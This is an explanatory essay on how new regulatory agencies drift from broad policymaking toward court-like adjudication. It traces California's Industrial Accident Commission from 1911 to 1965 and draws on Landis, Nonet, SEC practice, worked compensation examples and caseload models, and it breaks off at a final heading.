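# How new regulators lose their discretion and turn into routine adjudicators

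## What does it mean for an agency to lose its discretion?

An administrative agency is a government body, separate from the legislature and the ordinary courts, that carries out a statute in a particular field, such as railway rates, air pollution or injuries at work. Executive departments are as old as the United States, but Dudley (2021), in *Milestones in the Evolution of the Administrative State*, dates the first modern regulatory agency to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate what railroads charged. Scores of federal agencies now issue thousands of regulations a year, and the states have their own agencies.

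Some agencies begin with a broad mandate to study a problem, make policy and act without waiting for a complaint, and end up deciding disputes that other people bring to them. The standard example is California's Industrial Accident Commission, which the sociologist Philippe Nonet described in 1969 as a welfare agency that became a court. Discretion is the range of choices an official may lawfully make when no rule settles the matter. By that definition, an agency can become much more like a court while keeping most of its discretion, though people often call this change a loss of discretion.

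Legislatures give agencies discretion on purpose. James Landis, a lawyer who helped design the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the markets in shares and bonds, gave the usual reasons in *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* (1960). He wrote that Congress delegated because it had neither the time nor the capacity to handle such complicated fields itself, and that it sent disputes to agencies because the issues differed from those that courts traditionally handled. William O. Douglas (1938), then the SEC's chairman, said that Congress had isolated many problems without solving them, and that solving them by statute would have given business certainty, though often of a very arbitrary kind.

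The two main ways an agency can use its powers are rulemaking, which means issuing general rules for future cases, and adjudication, which means deciding the rights or duties of particular parties in a particular case. Dudley explains the different requirements for each under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies work. An agency that wants a new rule must publish a proposal and take public comments, while an agency that decides a case after a formal hearing must base its decision on substantial evidence. In both, the losers can usually ask for judicial review, in which a court checks what the agency did and can overturn it.

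Own-initiative action is work an agency starts itself, such as an inspection, a study or a new rule, without waiting for a claim. It overlaps with the other two, since an agency can open a case against a company as well as hear one that somebody else files. Rulemaking lends itself to initiative, though. In *Making Law Without Making Rules*, a 1981 article in the magazine *Regulation*, Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, listed the advantages people had seen in rulemaking: an agency could take up an issue when it wished, and could settle several related issues together instead of one at a time as cases raised them.

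### Landis's case for combining the powers

Landis made the classic argument for giving all of these powers to one body in his 1938 lectures at Yale, published as *The Administrative Process*. He had served on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, and had chaired the SEC. *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* (Cuéllar, 2015) describes him as defending agencies shortly after a presidential committee had called the independent ones a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government.

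Landis's argument starts from what courts do badly. *Administrative Policies and the Courts*, the last of the lectures, uses railway rates as the example. A court that struck down one rate in one lawsuit never had to ask what its method would do to the railroad's revenue as a whole, so judges developed no workable theory of rates. A commission that oversees the industry continuously can look at the whole schedule of rates and give orders for the future. Landis wanted "men bred to the facts" to shape policy in such fields, and judges to decide only the questions that lawyers are equipped to decide. He worried less about abuse of power than his opponents did. According to vLex's encyclopedia entry *Landis, James M. (1899–1964)*, he feared lethargic enforcement more.

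An agency can make policy by general rule or case by case, and Landis compared the two methods at his former employers, the SEC and the FTC. Congress had let the SEC define "manipulative, deceptive or otherwise fraudulent" practices by regulation. The SEC used this power, for example, to forbid brokers who controlled a customer's account from trading in it excessively. Landis expected a court reviewing that rule to ask only whether one could fairly call the practice fraudulent. The FTC had no express power to define "unfair methods of competition" by regulation, so it had to work out the meaning through cases. In the first such case to reach the Supreme Court, the FTC had ruled against a dominant dealer in cotton ties who refused to sell them unless the buyer also took a proportionate amount of cotton bagging. The Court reversed and decided for itself what the rule should be. Judges therefore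 had the final say on policy when an agency could act only through cases. Landis wished that Congress had given the FTC both methods.

Landis always saw some use in making policy through cases, and in 1960 he credited them with some successes, such as the line between private and public offerings of securities. But he wrote that cases raise issues by accident, while rulemaking leaves more room to plan, and that an agency needs another method where a run of decisions has failed to produce any pattern. That test is usable but slow, because the agency has to decide many cases before it can see that no pattern is forming.

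In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court left the choice between making a general rule and deciding case by case primarily to the agency. It upheld the SEC's refusal to let managers of a utility company convert, on equal terms with other holders, the stock they had bought while the company was reorganizing, even though no earlier rule forbade the purchases. Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II “Doctrine”*, think later lawyers have read far too much into an opinion that only four justices signed, and they object to taking people's property under a standard that the agency invents in the same case. Phillips (2021) defends policymaking by adjudication because it is fast and lets policy develop gradually, as the common law does. Both sides agree that an agency deciding cases may still be making policy.

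Landis's faith in experts has held up less well. Sagy (2017), in *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, says that later scholars widely discredited the idea of administrative expertise at the centre of his book, and Cuéllar finds that Landis never fully addressed the tension between expert decisions and democratic politics. Economists and lawyers also came to suspect agencies of capture, which means serving the industry they regulate. Capture is a separate complaint from lost discretion. The Civil Aeronautics Board had plenty of discretion, since it licensed airlines under a vague public-interest standard, and it used that discretion to favour the incumbents. According to a case study that Dudley quotes, it consistently refused to let new competitors in.

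### Three changes under one name

Fewer open choices, less initiative and more court-like procedure are different changes, and real agencies have had each without the others.

An agency can lose discretion when its officials have fewer choices open to them. Before the SEC wrote its rule on excessive trading, an official facing a broker who had churned a customer's account had to judge afresh whether that was fraud. Afterwards, the official only had to determine whether the trading was excessive. The SEC narrowed this choice on its own initiative and without a trial, relying, as Landis described, mostly on its own experience and the opinions of people who knew the markets. Some of the discretion also passed from the official to the commissioners, who can usually amend a rule they have written. An agency cannot amend a limit set by a statute or a court.

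An agency can lose control over what it works on and still have wide discretion in how it decides each case. The Federal Power Commission, which regulated natural gas prices, had 2,313 producers' rate cases pending in July 1960. It estimated that its existing staff would need 13 years to clear them, and that even with three times the staff it would not catch up until 2043, given the new cases expected in the meantime. Pending cases now determined what the Commission worked on. But Landis counted gas rates among the outstanding failures of policy, and the Commission had no workable pattern for deciding the cases, so each one still needed a fresh judgement. Such an agency is close to what the literature would call passive, meaning that it acts almost only on claims, complaints or filings brought by others. An agency can also be passive without working like a court. An office that pays pensions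 from paper forms is as passive as an agency can be, and it may never hold a hearing.

The SEC in 1938 had formal procedures but still took the initiative. Lane (1938), the Commission's general counsel, explained that when staff believed a company had filed a false statement about securities it meant to sell, they asked the commissioners to authorize a hearing. The company received notice and a detailed list of the alleged errors. A trial examiner heard testimony in public, each side could file proposed findings and a brief, and the examiner then wrote a report to which each side could object within five days. Either side could ask to argue before the commissioners. The lawyers who drafted the final opinion could not discuss the case with the examiner or the staff's trial lawyers. This procedure was very like a court's, but the Commission's own staff had started the case by reading the filing,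 and the Commission was also writing general rules.

More litigation also doesn't always make the law more settled. The Federal Employers' Liability Act let injured railway workers sue if they worked in interstate commerce. By Landis's count, questions under the Act reached the Supreme Court 172 times in twenty-five years, and the Act's boundaries were still undefined at the end. A ruling on whether a particular worker was in interstate commerce decided little beyond that worker's case.

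Nonet uses the term legalization for an agency's shift to working by legal rules, formal procedure and argument between opposing parties. The term includes both the narrowing of the agency's choices and the growth of procedure. Whether the agency must also become passive depends on how rules and precedents build up.

### One injured hand, thirty years apart

Suppose a state creates an accident board to run workers' compensation, which older sources call workmen's compensation. Under this system, employers fund payments for work injuries regardless of who was at fault. The statute requires the board to award "fair" amounts and allows it to inspect workplaces and write safety rules. The board and all the figures here are invented.

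In the board's first year, a sawyer loses the index and middle fingers of his right hand, and his ring finger heals stiff. He writes to the board. A commissioner visits the mill, talks to the foreman and the doctor, and learns that the man is fifty and has no other trade. She has no table or earlier case to consult. Six weeks after the accident, she awards him 110 weeks' wages. Because she also noticed that the saw had no guard, the board writes a rule that spring requiring guards on every saw of that type.

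In the thirtieth year, another sawyer of the same age, at another mill, suffers the same injury. The board now has a schedule, a table that assigns a number of weeks of compensation to each lost part of the body: 40 for the index finger, 30 for the middle finger and 20 for the ring finger. The insurer accepts the claims for the index and middle fingers, but its lawyer argues that the ring finger is only stiff, not lost. The sawyer's lawyer cites a decision from year fourteen in which the board treated a stiff finger as half a loss. That decision is a precedent, an earlier decision that later decisions follow, whether or not the law requires it. Nine months after the accident, the hearing officer follows it and awards 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 weeks, without anyone from the board having seen the saw. The sawyer's lawyer receives 8 of those weeks as a fee.

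The second sawyer gets 72 weeks where the first got 110, and his age and trade did not affect the award. Still, a less sympathetic commissioner in year one might have thought 50 weeks fair, and the first sawyer would have had no table or precedent to challenge her with. The second sawyer can predict his award, and he has a written record to take to court if the board gets it wrong. The delay hurts him more than it hurts the insurer. Justice Louis Brandeis made the same point about a real compensation statute in a dissent that Landis quoted, arguing that long litigation favours whoever can afford it.

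The employer can now forecast what an injury will cost, and the insurer can set a premium. Unlike most sawyers, the insurer is also a repeat player, a party that appears before an agency often and can invest in shaping its rules. The drawbacks are that somebody has to pay for the lawyers and nobody tells the mill owner about the missing guard until the next accident.

The board gains mostly in volume and consistency. It can pay thousands of undisputed claims from the schedule, treat like injuries alike and defend its awards in court, but it can no longer pay more to a man who has only one trade. It has also lost the mill visits from which it used to learn which safety rule to write next. The schedule did not require it to give up these visits. Clerks could have read awards off the schedule while commissioners used the time saved to go out and look at saws. Narrowing the board's choices would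 then have given it more initiative.

### What one could count

The most direct measure of an agency's initiative is the share of staff time spent on work the agency starts itself. Few agencies publish this figure, but workloads give some indication of it. Landis reported that one commissioner testified to making 18,000 decisions in five years, which comes to about fourteen every working day and leaves little time for planning. The share can also fall for other reasons, such as a lack of money. Between fiscal years 1950 and 1960, new securities filings at the SEC rose from 496 to 1,628 while its authorized staff fell from 1,060 to 954. An agency in that position may neglect its own projects even if its understanding of its job hasn't changed.

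One could measure how many choices an agency still has open by sampling decisions from different years and working out what share earlier decisions determined. Counting citations alone would overstate that share, because officials also cite precedents that did not affect the outcome. Sampling only contested cases would understate it, because parties tend to settle when a precedent is clear, and their cases never reach a written decision. The sample should therefore include settled claims.

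The number of new rules an agency issues each year is the easiest measure to count but the hardest to interpret. A steady flow suggests that the agency still plans ahead, but each new rule also removes some choices from the officials who later apply it. A decline may reflect ossification, in which growing procedural and judicial demands on each new rule slow rulemaking even though the agency wants to write more. Measuring how court-like the agency's procedure is would require another count, perhaps the share of cases with lawyers on both sides.

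All of these figures need an earlier baseline, because some agencies never had the discretion they might seem to have lost. The Environmental Protection Agency can set pollution standards only by rule, as Lawson and Postell note, while the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission can impose sanctions only by deciding cases. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes over unions, is harder to judge because it has chosen to act almost exclusively through adjudication, according to Open Casebook's *Agency Choice of Policy Instrument*. A low count of rules at the Board is evidence of drift only if the count was once higher.

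## How did California's accident commission become a court?

Nonet's account of a welfare agency that became a court begins with California's Industrial Accident Commission, which started work in 1914. The account reads rather differently if one begins with the state's first accident agency, the Industrial Accident Board of 1911. The board's only legal duty was to decide disputes, while the commission that succeeded it could also write safety rules, oversee a state insurance company and collect accident statistics. In 1965 the legislature voted to abolish the commission and replace it with a board that had only judicial powers.

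### A board with one duty

Before 1911, a Californian hurt at work had to sue the employer for negligence. These suits usually went badly for the worker, according to Shor (2021) in *The Evolution of Workers' Compensation Policy in California, 1911–1990*. The employer could argue that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the wage, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker had also been careless. Co-workers who feared for their jobs were reluctant to testify, and the employer's insurer generally sent lawyers against a worker who had none. Factory inspection did little to prevent injuries. An 1889 law required clean and ventilated workplaces but set no precise standards, and the state's Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 1912 that the law's provisions were "practically of no value".

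The Progressives, a reform faction of the Republican Party, won the governorship in 1910 after promising to make industry bear the cost of its accidents. Courts in other states had blocked such laws on constitutional grounds. A court struck down Maryland's 1902 act partly because it gave judicial power to an executive office, and New York's highest court struck down a compulsory scheme in March 1911, while California's legislature was still debating its bill. Senator Louis Roseberry therefore made compensation voluntary for employers. Those who chose it paid fixed benefits regardless of fault and in return escaped most lawsuits. Those who declined stayed under the old law, but the bill abolished two of their three defences and weakened the third. Both houses passed the Roseberry Act unanimously.

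The three members of the Industrial Accident Board settled disputes over the new benefits independently of the courts, but they had very few to settle. By December 1912 the scheme covered only about 45,000 of the state's 750,000 workers, or 6 per cent, partly because insurers charged three times as much for compensation cover as for ordinary liability cover. During 1912, injuries disabled 912 workers under the scheme for more than a week. All of them received the scheduled benefits, and only 10 needed a hearing.

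Reformers had expected something like this, since they assumed that employers and workers would cooperate over compensation with little intervention by officials. But 10 in 912 was a poor guide to what would happen once the law compelled everyone to join. The employers who volunteered averaged about 100 workers each, while the average California workplace had fewer than four. Many also insured themselves, so no outside insurer stood to gain by contesting the claim.

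The board's members had time to spare, and they saw their job as larger than the one the Act set out. Governor Hiram Johnson had appointed three Progressive activists: A. J. Pillsbury, who informally represented the public, Will French for organized labour and Willis Morrison for employers. Like most Progressives, they believed that specialists who collected enough facts could find the right answer to a problem of government. The 1911 Act did not direct them to collect facts, but in a special session in 1912, Roseberry carried a second law that required employers to keep records of injuries and authorized the board to gather statistics, study the causes and prevention of accidents, and compare systems of insurance. Farmers and small employers fought the reporting duty, and many won exemptions.

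The board put its figures to political use by publishing them to shock the public, and it told employers that compensation would improve relations with their workers. Of the 8,715 workers with longer disabilities whose employers had stayed under liability law, only 3,399, or 39 per cent, obtained a settlement. A lost thumb brought $66.94 and an eye $649.09. Settlements for deaths averaged $989, almost exactly one year's pay at the dead workers' average wage of $19 a week. The board estimated that employers and insurers under the liability system bore about a tenth of the wages that injured workers lost. The comparison favoured compensation partly because a no-fault scheme also pays workers who could never have proved negligence.

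In the same report, the board wrote that a state passes a compensation law "not primarily to establish justice between an employer and his injured employee", but to protect itself against one of the main causes of poverty. The statute had given the board's members a judge's job of doing justice between two parties, but within sixteen months they had told the governor in writing that this job was secondary.

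### Four jobs in one commission

In 1911 California's voters approved, by 147,567 to 65,255, a constitutional amendment that permitted compulsory compensation and allowed an accident board to settle disputes. The board then designed the compulsory law, and Shor finds that the final Act differed little from the board's plan. The plan gave a new Industrial Accident Commission four jobs: keeping injury statistics, issuing and enforcing safety orders, overseeing a state insurance fund, and deciding disputed claims. California combined powers in this way twenty-five years before Landis defended the idea in his lectures.

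The insurance fund was the board's response to the high premiums of 1911. The board compared four systems: leaving rates to the market, a state monopoly, state control of private insurers, and a state company that competed with private ones. It rejected a monopoly because covering every kind of employment would take "an army of officials". It chose competition, the system already used in New Zealand, where French was born. The State Compensation Insurance Fund would accept any employer at cost, and private insurers could keep whatever business they could do more cheaply. The board planned a staff of only 25 for the fund. It also hoped premiums would do much of the inspectors' work, and called insurance rates potentially "the most effective police force for making places of employment safe".

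The safety orders were the kind of rulemaking Landis later praised. They would have the force of law but be easier to change than a statute, and courts could review them. A writer in the *Labor Clarion*, the San Francisco Labor Council's newspaper, thought the new safety department was "tantamount to the passage of hundreds of minor safety acts". The board also asked for money for safety museums in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where employers could see how to guard their machines.

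The Act, chapter 176 in the California Legislature's *Statutes of California and Amendments to the Codes* (1913), gave the three commissioners a good deal of freedom to organize the work. They appointed a superintendent of safety, a manager for the insurance fund, and an attorney who could bring lawsuits on their instructions. They could hire as many statisticians, actuaries, inspectors and referees as they thought necessary, and the commission could dismiss any of these people at will. A referee or a single commissioner could hold any hearing or investigation, and the result became the commission's own decision once the commissioners approved it. The commission could therefore handle far more claims than three people could hear, but as the number of claims grew, the commissioners would spend more of their time reviewing other people's findings.

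Insurers and many employers fought the bill. Aetna, the second-largest liability insurer in the state, warned insurance agents that the state was about to take away their income. The *San Francisco Chronicle* objected to giving one commission so much power. In the Senate, opponents tried to make the law voluntary, remove state insurance and remove the safety provisions, but none of these proposals got more than six votes. Their proposal to limit each party to two of the three commissioners also lost, 27–7. The bill passed the Senate 30–5 and the Assembly 55–13, after the Assembly had exempted farm and household workers.

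The defeat of the party rule left the governor free to fill the commission with allies, and the Act gave private insurers a second reason to distrust the commission. The Act treated the state fund like any other insurance carrier, but the commissioners who oversaw the fund also judged workers' disputed claims against both the fund and its private competitors. Insurers could complain about this arrangement without finding any actual bias.

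The commission's early claims of success also deserve some caution. About a year after the Act took effect, some commission officials said the safety rules had cut accidents by half, the same reduction the board had predicted in 1913. The figure covered a single year and came from the agency that wrote the rules and collected the accident reports.

### Where the discretion lay

The commission was never free to award whatever it thought fair. The Act fixed the benefit for temporary disability at 65 per cent of earnings, with nothing for the first two weeks. For a permanent disability, the commission had to choose a percentage, *p*, which a formula converted into money. If *p* was below 70, the worker received 65 per cent of weekly earnings for 4 × *p* weeks. If *p* was 70 or more, the worker received 65 per cent for 240 weeks and then a pension for life of (*p* − 60) per cent of earnings.

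A worker who earned $20 a week received 65 per cent of that, or $13 a week, in benefits. With a rating of 25 per cent, he received them for 100 weeks, a total of $1,300, and each further point added $52. The step from 69 to 70 could be worth much more. At 69, he received $13 a week for 276 weeks, or $3,588, and nothing afterwards. At 70, he received $13 a week for 240 weeks, or $3,120, and then $2 a week for life. After about nine years, the higher rating had paid more in total. A worker who was hurt at 25 and lived to 65 would collect about $6,800 with a rating of 70, nearly twice as much as with a rating of 69.

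The formula fixed the payment once *p* was known, but the commission had a great deal of choice in setting *p*. The Act required it to consider the nature of the injury and the worker's occupation and age. The Act settled only a few cases in advance, such as the loss of both eyes or both hands, which always counted as total disability. Other states listed a fixed benefit for each lost finger or hand, as Shor points out, while California left its commission to draw up its own schedule. The commission therefore had discretion both in writing the schedule and in applying it. Writing the schedule would reduce its discretion in applying it, as happened with the SEC's rule on excessive trading.

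Other questions determined whether a worker received any compensation at all. The commission could award compensation only for an accident "arising out of and in the course of the employment". It could award none if the worker's intoxication or wilful misconduct had caused the injury. A farm labourer had no claim unless the employer had opted into the scheme, and neither did someone whose job was both casual and outside the employer's usual business. Insurers would face the same questions in later claims, so they had reason to spend more on arguing one than a single claim was worth.

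Surviving files show that people made such arguments early. According to the California State Archives' *Inventory of the Dept. of Industrial Relations Records* (2000), claims from 1911 to 1921 include hearing transcripts, written opinions, referees' reports and petitions for rehearing. The usual issues were whether the employer was liable, whether the worker had misbehaved, whether the claim came too late, how to rate the disability, and whether the worker was a farm hand or was employed in interstate commerce and so outside the state's jurisdiction. Parties brought exhibits, including x-rays in a 1914 claim against the Santa Fe railway and photographs of farm machinery in a 1915 claim.

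The archivists kept only a fifth of these files, and they chose some because the legal issue reached the California Supreme Court. The sample therefore makes the early commission look more litigious than it was. The claim numbers are a slightly better guide to its caseload. The railway claim, from November 1914, is number 1,227, and the farm machinery claim, from December 1915, is number 2,096. If the numbers follow the order of filing, workers brought about 870 claims in that series in thirteen months. Many of these probably ended without a contested hearing, but the old board had held only 10 hearings in a year.

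### How the other jobs left

The commission kept all its main jobs for at least thirteen years. In 1927 the legislature put California's separate labour agencies into a new Department of Industrial Relations, whose director coordinated the heads of five divisions. The commission joined and ran the Division of Industrial Accidents and Safety. It lost its independence from the rest of the labour administration, but it still controlled claims, safety work and the insurance fund.

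The main break came with a 1945 reorganization that Governor Earl Warren proposed and the legislature approved. Safety went to a new Division of Industrial Safety, with its own board of the department's director and four appointees. The insurance fund became independent. A restructured Division of Labor Statistics and Research took over statistical work, including figures on industrial accidents. It is less clear when the commission itself had stopped compiling accident figures, because a separate division for labor statistics had existed since 1927.

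| Job | 1914 | 1927 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed claims | Commission | Commission, within a division that it ran | Commission, with seven members instead of three |
| Safety orders and inspection | Commission | Same division | Division of Industrial Safety |
| State insurance fund | Commission oversaw it | Same division | Independent |
| Accident statistics | Commission | Uncertain; a labour statistics division also existed | Division of Labor Statistics and Research |

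The enlarged commission sat in two panels, one in San Francisco and one in Los Angeles. Referees heard claims around the state, and a Permanent Disability Rating Bureau recommended disability percentages. The California State Archives describe the commission in this period as a "court of limited jurisdiction" charged with ensuring that workers and their dependants promptly received their legal benefits. By the early 1960s, fifty years after the board had counted California's injuries, the statistics division, a separate agency, was publishing annual summaries of the commission's decisions.

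In 1963 the legislature set up a Workmen's Compensation Study Commission, whose seven members the governor appointed. Its hearings in 1964 focused on the causes of litigation, including late payments, conflicting medical evaluations and the rating of permanent disability. Those who wrote to it included a senior vice-president of the Industrial Indemnity Company, an actuary from the body that rated insurance risks, and an attorney for the California Workmen's Compensation Institute. The study commission reported in April 1965. The legislature adopted its recommendations, abolished the Industrial Accident Commission and gave that commission's judicial powers to a new Workmen's Compensation Appeals Board. In 1974 "workmen's" became "workers'" in the names of both the system and the board.

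### Nonet's explanation

Nonet published *Administrative Justice* four years after the commission was abolished. By his account, the commission had ended as a "relatively passive arbitrator" of disputed claims. He looks for the explanation in the growth of legal rules and doctrines, the demands of legal procedure, and the way legal process and institutional change affect each other. His subtitle, *Advocacy and Change in a Government Agency*, suggests that the people who argued before the commission also played a part.

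Suppose a commissioner at an agency like this one thinks of a claim as a family about to fall into poverty. He will be inclined to help the worker find a doctor, fill in the form and collect the evidence. The insurer then objects that its judge is working for the other side. The commissioner can answer the objection most easily by doing less and waiting for each party to bring its own evidence. A worker without a lawyer now does worse, so unions begin to supply representatives, and the insurer already has some. Each side starts to cite earlier decisions, and the commissioner has to respond in a written opinion that a court might read. After some years, a commissioner who went to look at the saw that had injured a worker would seem to be acting improperly.

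The record supports some of these steps better than others. Insurers and newspapers distrusted the commission before it opened, and they had a fair argument because it was to be both judge and insurance company. Written opinions, rehearings and appeals to the state's highest court all appear within the first decade. By 1964 litigation was enough of a problem that the study commission investigated its causes. The commissioner's change of heart is harder to establish. Outside distrust doesn't prove that officials gave way to it, and we can't tell from a transcript whether the person presiding had helped the claimant beforehand.

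Nonet didn't conclude that law must always have this effect. He also sets out conditions that permit or restrain a legal process highly responsive to social needs. One such condition might be that an agency has its own experts. The commission's Medical Bureau assessed whether the medical terms of a compromise settlement were adequate, even though both parties had already agreed to settle. An arbitrator who cared only about resolving the dispute would have had no reason to check. The commission could do so because it had its own doctors and didn't have to rely on the parties' medical evidence. It therefore kept some of its old concern for the worker's welfare, even though it otherwise looked like a court.

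### Law or the legislature?

The most obvious difficulty for an explanation based on legal precedent is that the commission lost its other jobs by statute. Precedents about wilful misconduct may change how commissioners think, but they can't take away the commission's safety work or its insurance fund. The legislature removed both in a single act in 1945, and after that the commission could not inspect factories or set premiums, however active its members wished to be. Most of what looks like a loss of initiative between 1914 and 1965 came from that act.

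The commission was still doing safety work in the 1930s, when it approved individual safety devices. Its accident investigation reports survive from 1929 onwards, with recommendations for preventing a recurrence, and its inspection summaries survive from 1936. These records weaken one possible defense of Nonet, that the legislature only recognized what had already happened. On this view, the commissioners had gradually come to spend their days on claims, safety and insurance had become secondary, and Warren's reorganization put those two functions where someone would look after them. This is plausible, and the growth in claims gives it some support.

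One of these devices, the Oberti window-washing platform, is awkward for both sides. In October 1941 and January 1942 the commission held three hearings on whether to withdraw or restore its approval of the platform, at the request of an outside group represented by Cushing and Cushing. A commissioner presided, along with a deputy commissioner and the head of the accident-prevention bureau, and the file contains transcripts and photographs of the platform. Commissioners therefore still took part in safety decisions three years before they lost the power to make them, which counts against the idea of a long retreat. But they were deciding about one product, at an outside group's request, after transcribed hearings. Legal procedure had spread from the claims into the safety work, as one would expect from Nonet's theory.

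The 1945 act was also probably not mainly about the commission. The same reorganization moved fire safety out of the department, took immigrant-aid work away from the housing division, and reassigned the enforcement of labour laws. Warren seems to have been sorting the whole department by function. The commission did four different things, so it would have been an obvious candidate for splitting even without the growth of legal doctrine. Another good reason for the split, also independent of doctrine, was the conflict between judging claims and overseeing an insurer, which had been in the Act since 1913.

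The explanation from law better explains any loss of the commission's discretion in individual cases. The legislature did not take away the commission's power to rate disabilities or interpret the phrases in the Act. If those choices narrowed, it was because of the schedule, the rating bureau's recommendations, court rulings and the commission's own earlier decisions. The commission had written the schedule itself. The large number of rulings doesn't show how far the choices had narrowed by 1965.

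### Back to 1911?

On paper, the Appeals Board of 1965 was close to what the legislature had created in 1911, a body outside the ordinary courts that decided only compensation disputes. Someone who compared only those two statutes would see no drift. The broad commission would look like an interruption, during which three ambitious officials and a sympathetic governor gave a tribunal several other jobs, and a later governor took those jobs away.

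That reading is right that California's agency started with a narrow mandate, but it leaves out what the first board did. Its members had no power except to judge, yet they got a second statute within about a year, published an attack on the existing liability system and designed the law that replaced it. The wording of the mandate can't explain why the agency was very active in 1912 and, if Nonet is right, passive by the 1960s, because the formal mandate was the same at both times.

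Several other things had changed. The first board heard fewer than one case a month, while the commission of the 1950s needed seven members and a staff of referees to keep up with its claims. In the first board's time, nobody else in California was compiling useful accident figures or writing safety standards. After 1945 there was a division for each of these jobs, and a commissioner who took one up would have been duplicating a colleague's work. Pillsbury, French and Morrison also had political backing, from a governor who shared their aims and a senator who would carry their bills. Without it, their enthusiasm might have achieved very little.

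California did not stop inspecting workplaces when its accident commission did. The new safety division had sections for boilers, construction, elevators, electrical work, general industry, mining and petroleum. Its engineers investigated deaths, injuries and complaints, and inspected workplaces to prevent accidents. In the late 1950s it was cancelling old device approvals of the Oberti kind, because the devices no longer needed them. A sawyer who wanted a guard on his saw could still hope for a visit from a state inspector. But no single agency could still connect his injury with the premium his employer paid and the safety order his employer had ignored. How much this loss mattered depends on how often the commission had made that connection before 1945.

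One case can't separate these causes, because claims multiplied, lawyers became more prominent, doctrine grew and the legislature reorganized the commission, all within the same few decades. Nonet also knew the outcome when he wrote, which makes it easy to treat every earlier hearing as a step towards it. The California case shows that an agency with broad powers and reforming founders can end up as a tribunal, but not how often this happens or whether the commission would have stayed active if the legislature had left its powers alone. Other states with similar statutes but different ways of dividing the work are a better test of that.

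California allows one comparison within the state, because its safety inspectors worked under an agency that judged claims until 1945 and under one that did not afterwards. The California State Archives hold samples of their work reports from 1936 to 1955, which record the kinds and numbers of inspections and the hours spent on them. If inspections per engineer rose soon after the split, that would suggest that claims had been crowding out the commission's other work, as the explanation from law implies. If they stayed level, that would suggest that claims had not been holding back the safety work, and that the legislature's decision to move it explains most of the commission's passivity. The comparison would be rough, because the reports cover only some weeks and months of each year and the war disrupted staffing and industry in the middle of the period.

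## Why do rules and precedents pile up, and how do they bind?

A growing caseload can crowd out inspections at any agency whose staff stays the same size, whether or not claims did so in California. It also gives officials a reason to write rules and reuse old decisions, because both save time. Other pressures then make it hard to depart from those rules and decisions.

### How a caseload uses up the year

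Suppose an agency has 50 staff who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 80,000 hours in all. It spends half that time on claims and the other half on inspections, studies and new rules. Claims grow by 7 per cent a year, each one takes as long as before, and the agency hires nobody. After *t* years, claims need 40,000 × 1.07^*t* hours. They take up all 80,000 when 1.07^*t* = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln 1.07, or about 10.2 years.

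| Year | Hours needed for claims | Hours left for own-initiative work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 56,100 | 23,900 |
| 8 | 68,700 | 11,300 |
| 10 | 78,700 | 1,300 |
| 11 | 84,200 | None, and a backlog of 4,200 |

This agency can lose its time for inspections without anyone deciding to give them up. In the first year it loses 2,800 of its 40,000 free hours, which a manager might hardly notice. In the tenth year it loses about 5,100 of the remaining 6,500.

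The model assumes that claims always come first. This is usually realistic, because a claimant who waits too long can complain to a legislator or go to court, while a worker whose saw nobody inspected doesn't know that an inspector would otherwise have come. A manager could instead reserve 20,000 hours for the agency's own work. Claims would fill the other 60,000 hours in about six years, and then a queue would build up.

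The result depends heavily on how long each claim takes. The free hours run out in just under eight years if lawyers slow claims by 2 per cent a year, but last more than eighteen years if schedules and precedents speed claims up by 3 per cent a year. An agency that cares about its inspections therefore has good reason to settle as many questions as it can in advance.

### From one award to a rule

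Suppose an accident board awards a sawyer 50 weeks' wages for a crushed thumb. A month later, another sawyer with the same injury asks for 50 weeks too. The official handling his claim can award 50, which needs no explanation, or award a different amount and explain why. If he gets 50 and a third worker with the same injury asks for 60, the insurer will cite the first two awards against the claim. The first official may have meant to decide only one case, but her figure now limits what her colleagues can award without an argument.

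Agencies can rely on precedents even where the law forbids it. *Illuminating a Bureaucratic Shadow World* (Jacobs, 2001) describes how California's agencies treated their old decisions before a statute on the subject took effect in 1997. The state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews agencies' regulations, held that an agency could not rely on past decisions as precedents unless a statute allowed it. Some agencies agreed and officially treated their old decisions as legally irrelevant, but their hearing officers kept using them without citing them, to avoid working out the same legal questions again and again. The public could see most agencies' decisions only through back channels or public-records requests, so agency staff and a few close observers had an advantage. Jacobs doesn't measure how often this happened, and uncited reliance would be very hard to count.

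Courts add to the pressure by requiring reasons. In 1943, in an earlier decision in the *Chenery* case, the Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds that the agency itself gave. An official who awards 10 weeks for a stiff finger therefore has to write down why, and her reason will usually apply to other cases. If she writes that a stiff finger still helps the hand to grip, that applies to almost every stiff finger. If she awards 15 weeks for a similar injury the following year, the insurer's lawyer can tell a court that the agency has contradicted itself. Her safest course is to copy a reason that a court has already accepted.

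A reason that depends on the details of one case, as in the Supreme Court's rulings on injured railway workers, binds much less.

### Rules within weeks

Price controls show how quickly a new agency can accumulate rules. On 15 August 1971 President Nixon froze prices, rents, wages and salaries for 90 days and set up a Cost of Living Council. The Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, the subjects of Robert Kagan's case study *Regulatory Justice* (1978), administered the freeze together and built up a body of rules within weeks.

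The wording of the freeze helps explain why. The ceiling was the highest rate at which a seller had made "a substantial volume of actual transactions" during an earlier base period, according to the opinion in *Amalgamated Meat Cutters & Butcher Workmen v. Connally*, a union's lawsuit over the freeze. A shop that had raised a price and then sold three items would need to know whether three was substantial. A landlord with one flat had only one transaction to go by. A college might have announced higher fees before the freeze without collecting any. Sellers all over the country had such questions at the same time, and each would soon hear if a competitor got a more generous answer, so officials needed answers that their colleagues could repeat.

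The freeze counts against the idea that an agency takes decades to accumulate many rules. It doesn't show whether the demand for consistency or the fear of litigation produces them, since the union was already asking judges to strike down the Act behind the freeze. The wartime Office of Price Administration is better evidence. Nathanson, in *The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942*, reports that the Office had issued 105 price schedules before its head took office under that Act, and that it had had practically no contact with the courts. But setting prices was the Office's main job, so the schedules show planned rulemaking under pressure more than a gradual build-up of precedents.

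### A rule to point to

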